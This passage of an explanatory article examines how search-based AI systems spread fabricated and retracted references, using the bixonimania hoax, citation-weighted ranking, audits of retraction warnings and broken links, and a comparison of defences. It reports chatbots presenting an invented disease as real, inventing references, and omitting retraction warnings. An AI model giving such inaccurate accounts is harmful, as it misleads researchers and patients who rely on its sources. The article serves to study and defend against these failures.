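2. A search engine compares each search with the titles, abstracts or passages in its index and returns perhaps a few hundred candidates.
3. A ranking program sorts the candidates by how well they fit the question, often with a bonus for papers that have many citations, and keeps the top ten or twenty.
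4. The model reads text from those documents, which may be the full paper but is often only the abstract or a short extract.
5. The model writes an answer and attaches references to its claims.
6. In some systems, a program looks up each reference before the user sees the answer.

OpenScholar, which Akari Asai and colleagues described in *Nature* in February 2026, searches a store of 45 million open-access papers and ranks the results partly by citation count. After writing a draft, the model reviews it for weaknesses, searches for anything missing, and checks the citations against the passages it found. In the team's tests, 78–90% of the references GPT-4o gave without a search tool were fabricated, while OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts.

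Systems that search the literature get much of this advantage by copying references from stored records, but if a record is false, they copy the false reference too.

### Where false records get in

A false record can enter through the index itself. Suppose a researcher asks how data are changing the way governments run schools, and the index contains the citation-only entry for "Education Governance and Datafication", the article that Williamson and Piattoeva never wrote. The title fits the question very well, so the search engine finds it. The entry had 43 citations when Tay reported on it, which could also move it up the ranking. For example, suppose the program calculates

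score = r + 0.1 × log₁₀(1 + c)

where r is the relevance, from 0 to 1, and c is the number of citations. A real article with a relevance of 0.85 and 3 citations scores 0.91. The nonexistent one, with a relevance of 0.80 and 43 citations, scores 0.96 and comes out ahead. These weights are invented, but any bonus for citations favours a false work that many people have already copied.

When a search returns an entry for a fabricated reference, the model has no article to read. A well-designed system drops the entry. A system that works from titles and short extracts may pass it on, and the model may guess the article's argument from its title. If the final check is only a title search, it finds the same entry and seems to confirm the reference.

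If the researcher publishes a paper with this reference, the entry will have 44 citations and may rank higher for the next person. In the simple copying model, each paper prompts the same number of later authors to consider a false reference. With a search tool that ranks highly cited entries higher, that number could grow as the reference spreads, so a few false references could become much more common than in the model.

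A system can also pick up a nonexistent study from a real article that cites it. The model may repeat the finding that the article attributes to the study and copy the reference from the article's list. Removing citation-only entries from the index wouldn't prevent this, because every document the system opened was real.

General chatbots also search ordinary web pages, including blog posts and news stories. A page that repeats a false claim may have no reference list, which leaves even less to check.

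### When a check counts citations as proof

The program used in the Cornell team's audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, accepts a title it can't otherwise match if Google Scholar shows at least three citations of it, so it misses any fabricated work that enough authors have cited.

A higher threshold wouldn't solve the problem. Requiring 50 citations would reject the Williamson and Piattoeva entry, based on the count Tay reported, but would still accept Elsevier's phantom reference, which has more than 500. It would also reject many real books that few people cite.

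Three citations to a work are good evidence that it exists only if all three authors saw the work. If two of them copied the reference from the first, or all three got it from the same search tool, the extra citations add no evidence. The Cornell team warns that as false entries accumulate in scholarly databases, they may become harder to detect.

The audit of biomedical papers by Topaz's team also used Google Scholar, along with PubMed, Crossref and OpenAlex, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*. If that audit counted a citation-only entry as a match, it too missed the most widely repeated fabrications. The same comparison doesn't list Google Scholar among the databases used by the five checking programs, so these programs should be less vulnerable to this mistake, but they should also raise more false alarms about real works that the other databases lack.

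### The invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students where language models get their information. She invented an eye condition called bixonimania, and she and her team put two posts about it on the blogging site Medium, the first in mid-March 2024, and two papers on the server Preprints.org. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says she expected some kind of filter to keep her fake papers out of chatbots' answers.

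The preprint *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) appeared on 26 April under four invented names, Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep. It describes a pink discolouration of the eyelids that may come from blue light and affects about one person in 90,000. It also describes a program that detects the condition with 92% accuracy. *Bixonimania* (2024) followed on 6 May, credited to Izgubljenovic and three other invented authors. It reports a randomised trial in which four weeks of blue light made people's eyelids pinker.

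Anyone who read either preprint with care would have noticed the jokes. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser". The results section of the April preprint includes the words "this entire paper is made up". The trial recruited "fifty made-up individuals" and found the strongest effect in skin types Q and Z, although the scale dermatologists use runs from I to VI. The "blue" light had wavelengths of 500–700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red. The listed funder was the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, and the authors thank a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory on the USS Enterprise.

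Chatbots still presented bixonimania, an invented disease, as real. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said too much blue light caused it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit the condition.

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around training data, particularly Common Crawl, but the timing of these first answers suggests that the chatbots used search. Models usually come out months after developers collect their training text, so a chatbot that answered questions in April about a disease first mentioned in March had very probably looked it up. The April preprint didn't appear until the 26th, so unless the answers date from the last five days of the month, the chatbots were relying on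 blog posts alone. Later answers could have come from search or training.

The wording of the questions also matters, because some of the answers came from questions that named bixonimania. Such questions are a hard test for a search system. At first, every page containing the word was part of the hoax, so there was no accurate page to rank first. A cautious model could still have detected the small number of sources, or the jokes further into the text.

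Chatbots also suggested bixonimania in response to descriptions of symptoms. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that they first offered likelier explanations, such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and brought up bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. That is less alarming than suggesting it first, though a worried person might well continue the conversation that far. These are individual exchanges, so they can't show how often chatbots made the mistake.

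### From the chatbots to a journal

In November 2024, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* in the medical journal *Cureus*. They studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes and found that those with darker circles spent more time looking at screens, with an average of 3.1 hours for mild cases and 6.6 hours for severe ones. They also described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and cited the May preprint.

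The journal retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. According to the notice, *Retraction* (2026), the editorial staff no longer had confidence in the work because of three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease. The three researchers disagreed with the decision. The false claim was one sentence of background and was not used to produce the measurements, but the retraction covers them too.

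The researchers may have got the preprint from a chatbot or found it themselves. Upworthy's *A researcher published a paper on a made-up disease* reports that it appeared in Google Scholar. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation in a peer-reviewed journal then made bixonimania look more real to chatbots. This is plausible because a search would now return a journal article as well as preprints and blog posts. Testing it would require comparing chatbots' answers to the same questions before and after the article came out.

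The preprint cited in the *Cureus* paper existed, its link worked, and its title and authors matched the record, so the reference wasn't fabricated. Checking the sentence against the preprint would have raised little suspicion either, because the preprint does link bixonimania to blue light. The one clear discrepancy is that Banchhor and colleagues say further research is under way, whereas the preprint only calls for it.

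The preprints contain fabricated references. *Bixonimania* cites a journal article about managing the disease dated 2023, the year before Osmanovic Thunström's team introduced the disease. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* compares its results with a study by "Wright (2023)", but its reference list dates that study to 2022. Another entry in the list is labelled "Fictional Reference". A system that follows references from one paper to the next could collect these references as further evidence that the disease exists.

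*Nature* reported the experiment on 7 April 2026. Three days later Preprints.org withdrew the May preprint, and the notice, *Withdrawn*, gives the reason as "fabricated and non-authentic content". According to Upworthy, Osmanovic Thunström had decided to take the papers down so that language models would stop collecting them. After *Nature*'s report, several chatbots began to give corrected answers. Search makes such quick corrections possible because a system can find news coverage without new training, but most fabricated references never get any coverage.

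### Retracted papers

Retracted papers should be easier for a search system to handle than invented ones, because publishers and indexes label them. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether three chatbots would notice retractions. From PubMed, they selected 93 stem-cell papers with "retracted" or "retraction" in the title and turned each paper's conclusion into a question, such as which study concludes that a certain treatment may help against a brain tumour.

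| Chatbot | Answers that used a retracted paper | Answers that mentioned the retraction | Answers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 of 93 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 of 93 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 of 93 | 0 | 82 |

Naming the retracted paper was the correct answer to these questions, so the failure was in not warning about the retraction. ChatGPT gave no warning in 28 of the 74 answers that used a retracted paper (38%), and Grok gave none in 37 of 69 (54%). (Elsewhere the article gives Grok's total as 53 instead of 69. If 32 answers still included a warning, the share without one would fall to 40%.) When ChatGPT did mention a retraction, it also explained the reason and advised caution.

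DeepSeek almost never used a retracted paper, but it wasn't screening them out. It fabricated references in 82 of its 93 answers, and for all 20 questions about papers that had not been retracted. Some of the invented titles were so close to the real ones that searching for them brought up the retracted paper.

None of the chatbots described any of those 20 sound papers as retracted. They might therefore have been able to warn more often without giving many false warnings, though 20 papers is a small test.

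All three models are now old, and most people ask different kinds of questions. Someone who asks whether a treatment works might get an answer based on several papers, so one retracted study would matter less. But the answer might also include that study's result without naming the study, and then the user couldn't check whether it had been retracted. The team found these papers through their titles in PubMed, so a search system could have found the warnings the same way.

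### Search compared with memory

Search greatly reduces the number of fabricated references, even if the literature it draws on contains some. When Topaz and colleagues tested models without search, the five released in 2026 fabricated a reference in 35.3% of their answers. If a system instead picked references at random from published papers and never checked them, about 0.27% of those from PubMed Central and about 1.9% of those from SSRN would be fabricated, based on the Cornell team's estimates for August 2025. Those rates are roughly 130 and 18 times lower than the rate without search.

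This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of search. The test passages may have been unusually hard, and a system that ranks by citations would choose the most widely repeated fabrications more often than if it chose at random. But the gap is so large that search would probably still do much better under less favourable assumptions.

But the errors that remain when an AI system searches the literature are harder to notice. A model working from memory usually generates a different title each time, and a search for that title finds nothing. A search system can give the same false reference to everyone who asks about the subject, and anyone who looks it up will find the false record the system relied on.

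A system with a search tool may also fail to use what it finds. Rao and colleagues checked whether the broken links in chatbots' answers had ever worked. For OpenAI's deep research agent, about 65% of the broken links had an archived copy, so they had once led to real pages. For four simpler OpenAI systems with search, none of the roughly 110 broken links had one. Rao and colleagues think the agent may have cited only pages it had visited, while the simpler systems may have written some addresses without relying on the search results, but they couldn't inspect the systems to confirm this.

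More references don't make an answer more reliable either. In one of the team's two tests, Google's deep research agent gave the most links, an average of 113 per question, and had the highest share of invented ones. In the other test, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links that were broken, including some that once worked, ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine, where a reader may most need to check the source.

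A search system can easily check whether references exist. The link checker that Rao and colleagues gave to three models has only 83 lines of code, and it nearly eliminated confirmed broken links. But it would have accepted links to the bixonimania preprints until the server withdrew them.

### Defences

The table compares five defences against three kinds of false source.

| Defence | Citation-only entry for a fabricated work | Chimeric reference with the right identifier | Bixonimania preprint before its withdrawal | Main drawback |
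|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude citation-only entries | Removed | Not affected | Not affected | Loses real books and reports that aren't online |
| Follow the identifier | Usually nothing to follow | Passes | Passes | Some real works have no identifier or a broken one |
| Compare title and authors with the publisher's record | No record found | Caught if the comparison is strict | Passes | Real author lists and titles can vary |
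| Require the full text | Removed | Caught if the system compares the text with the entry | Passes unless the model heeds the jokes | Loses papers behind paywalls |
| Check that the source supports the claim | Nothing to check | May pass, because the real work may support the claim | Passes | Slower and harder to automate |

A program can quickly follow a reference's identifier, but it also has to compare the reference's details with those of the paper it finds. If it only tested whether the link works, it would accept a fabricated reference with an unrelated paper's identifier.

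A program that compares a reference with the record has to check that every author in the record appears in the reference, and that every author in the reference appears in the record. İlter found a reference to CodeMixBench, a real preprint by Sheokand and Sawant, with the correct identifier but an altered title and two additional authors. A program that checked only for the real authors would find both and miss the two who were added.

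A system also needs a way to handle databases that don't respond. İlter's corrected audit separates references that were checked and not found from those that couldn't be checked. An agent that treats every failed lookup as proof of fabrication will reject real papers whenever a server is down, but treating failed lookups as passes will let false references through. It is safer to retry the lookup and, if it fails again, tell the user that the reference is unchecked.

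Requiring the full text is the strongest protection against works that don't exist, since nobody can supply the text of an article that was never written. A store of complete papers, like OpenScholar's, provides this protection for any reference drawn from it, but it leaves out much of the paywalled literature and doesn't protect against a nonexistent study described in one of the stored papers. To guard against that, the system has to open the original study before repeating its findings, or make clear that it is relying on another paper's account.

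A fixed store can also miss retractions, because a copy saved before a paper was retracted has no warning unless the system updates it. Checking each cited paper's current status just before answering would take little effort, and would have flagged the *Cureus* paper from 30 March 2026 onwards.

Checking whether a source supports a claim could do the most good, because it would also catch ordinary quotation errors, which are far more common than fabricated references. But it is also the least reliable check when automated. The Cornell team calls it an open challenge, with detection methods still under development. If the source does not support the claim, the system should reconsider the claim as well as the reference.

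None of the five defences reliably catches bixonimania, because the preprint existed and made the claim. To catch it, a system would have had to judge whether the evidence was believable, for instance by checking whether anyone had independently observed the disease. By the end of 2024 a search could return two blog posts, two preprints and a journal article, but none of them led to evidence that the disease existed. The blog posts and preprints came from the same team, and the article's only source for bixonimania was one of the preprints.
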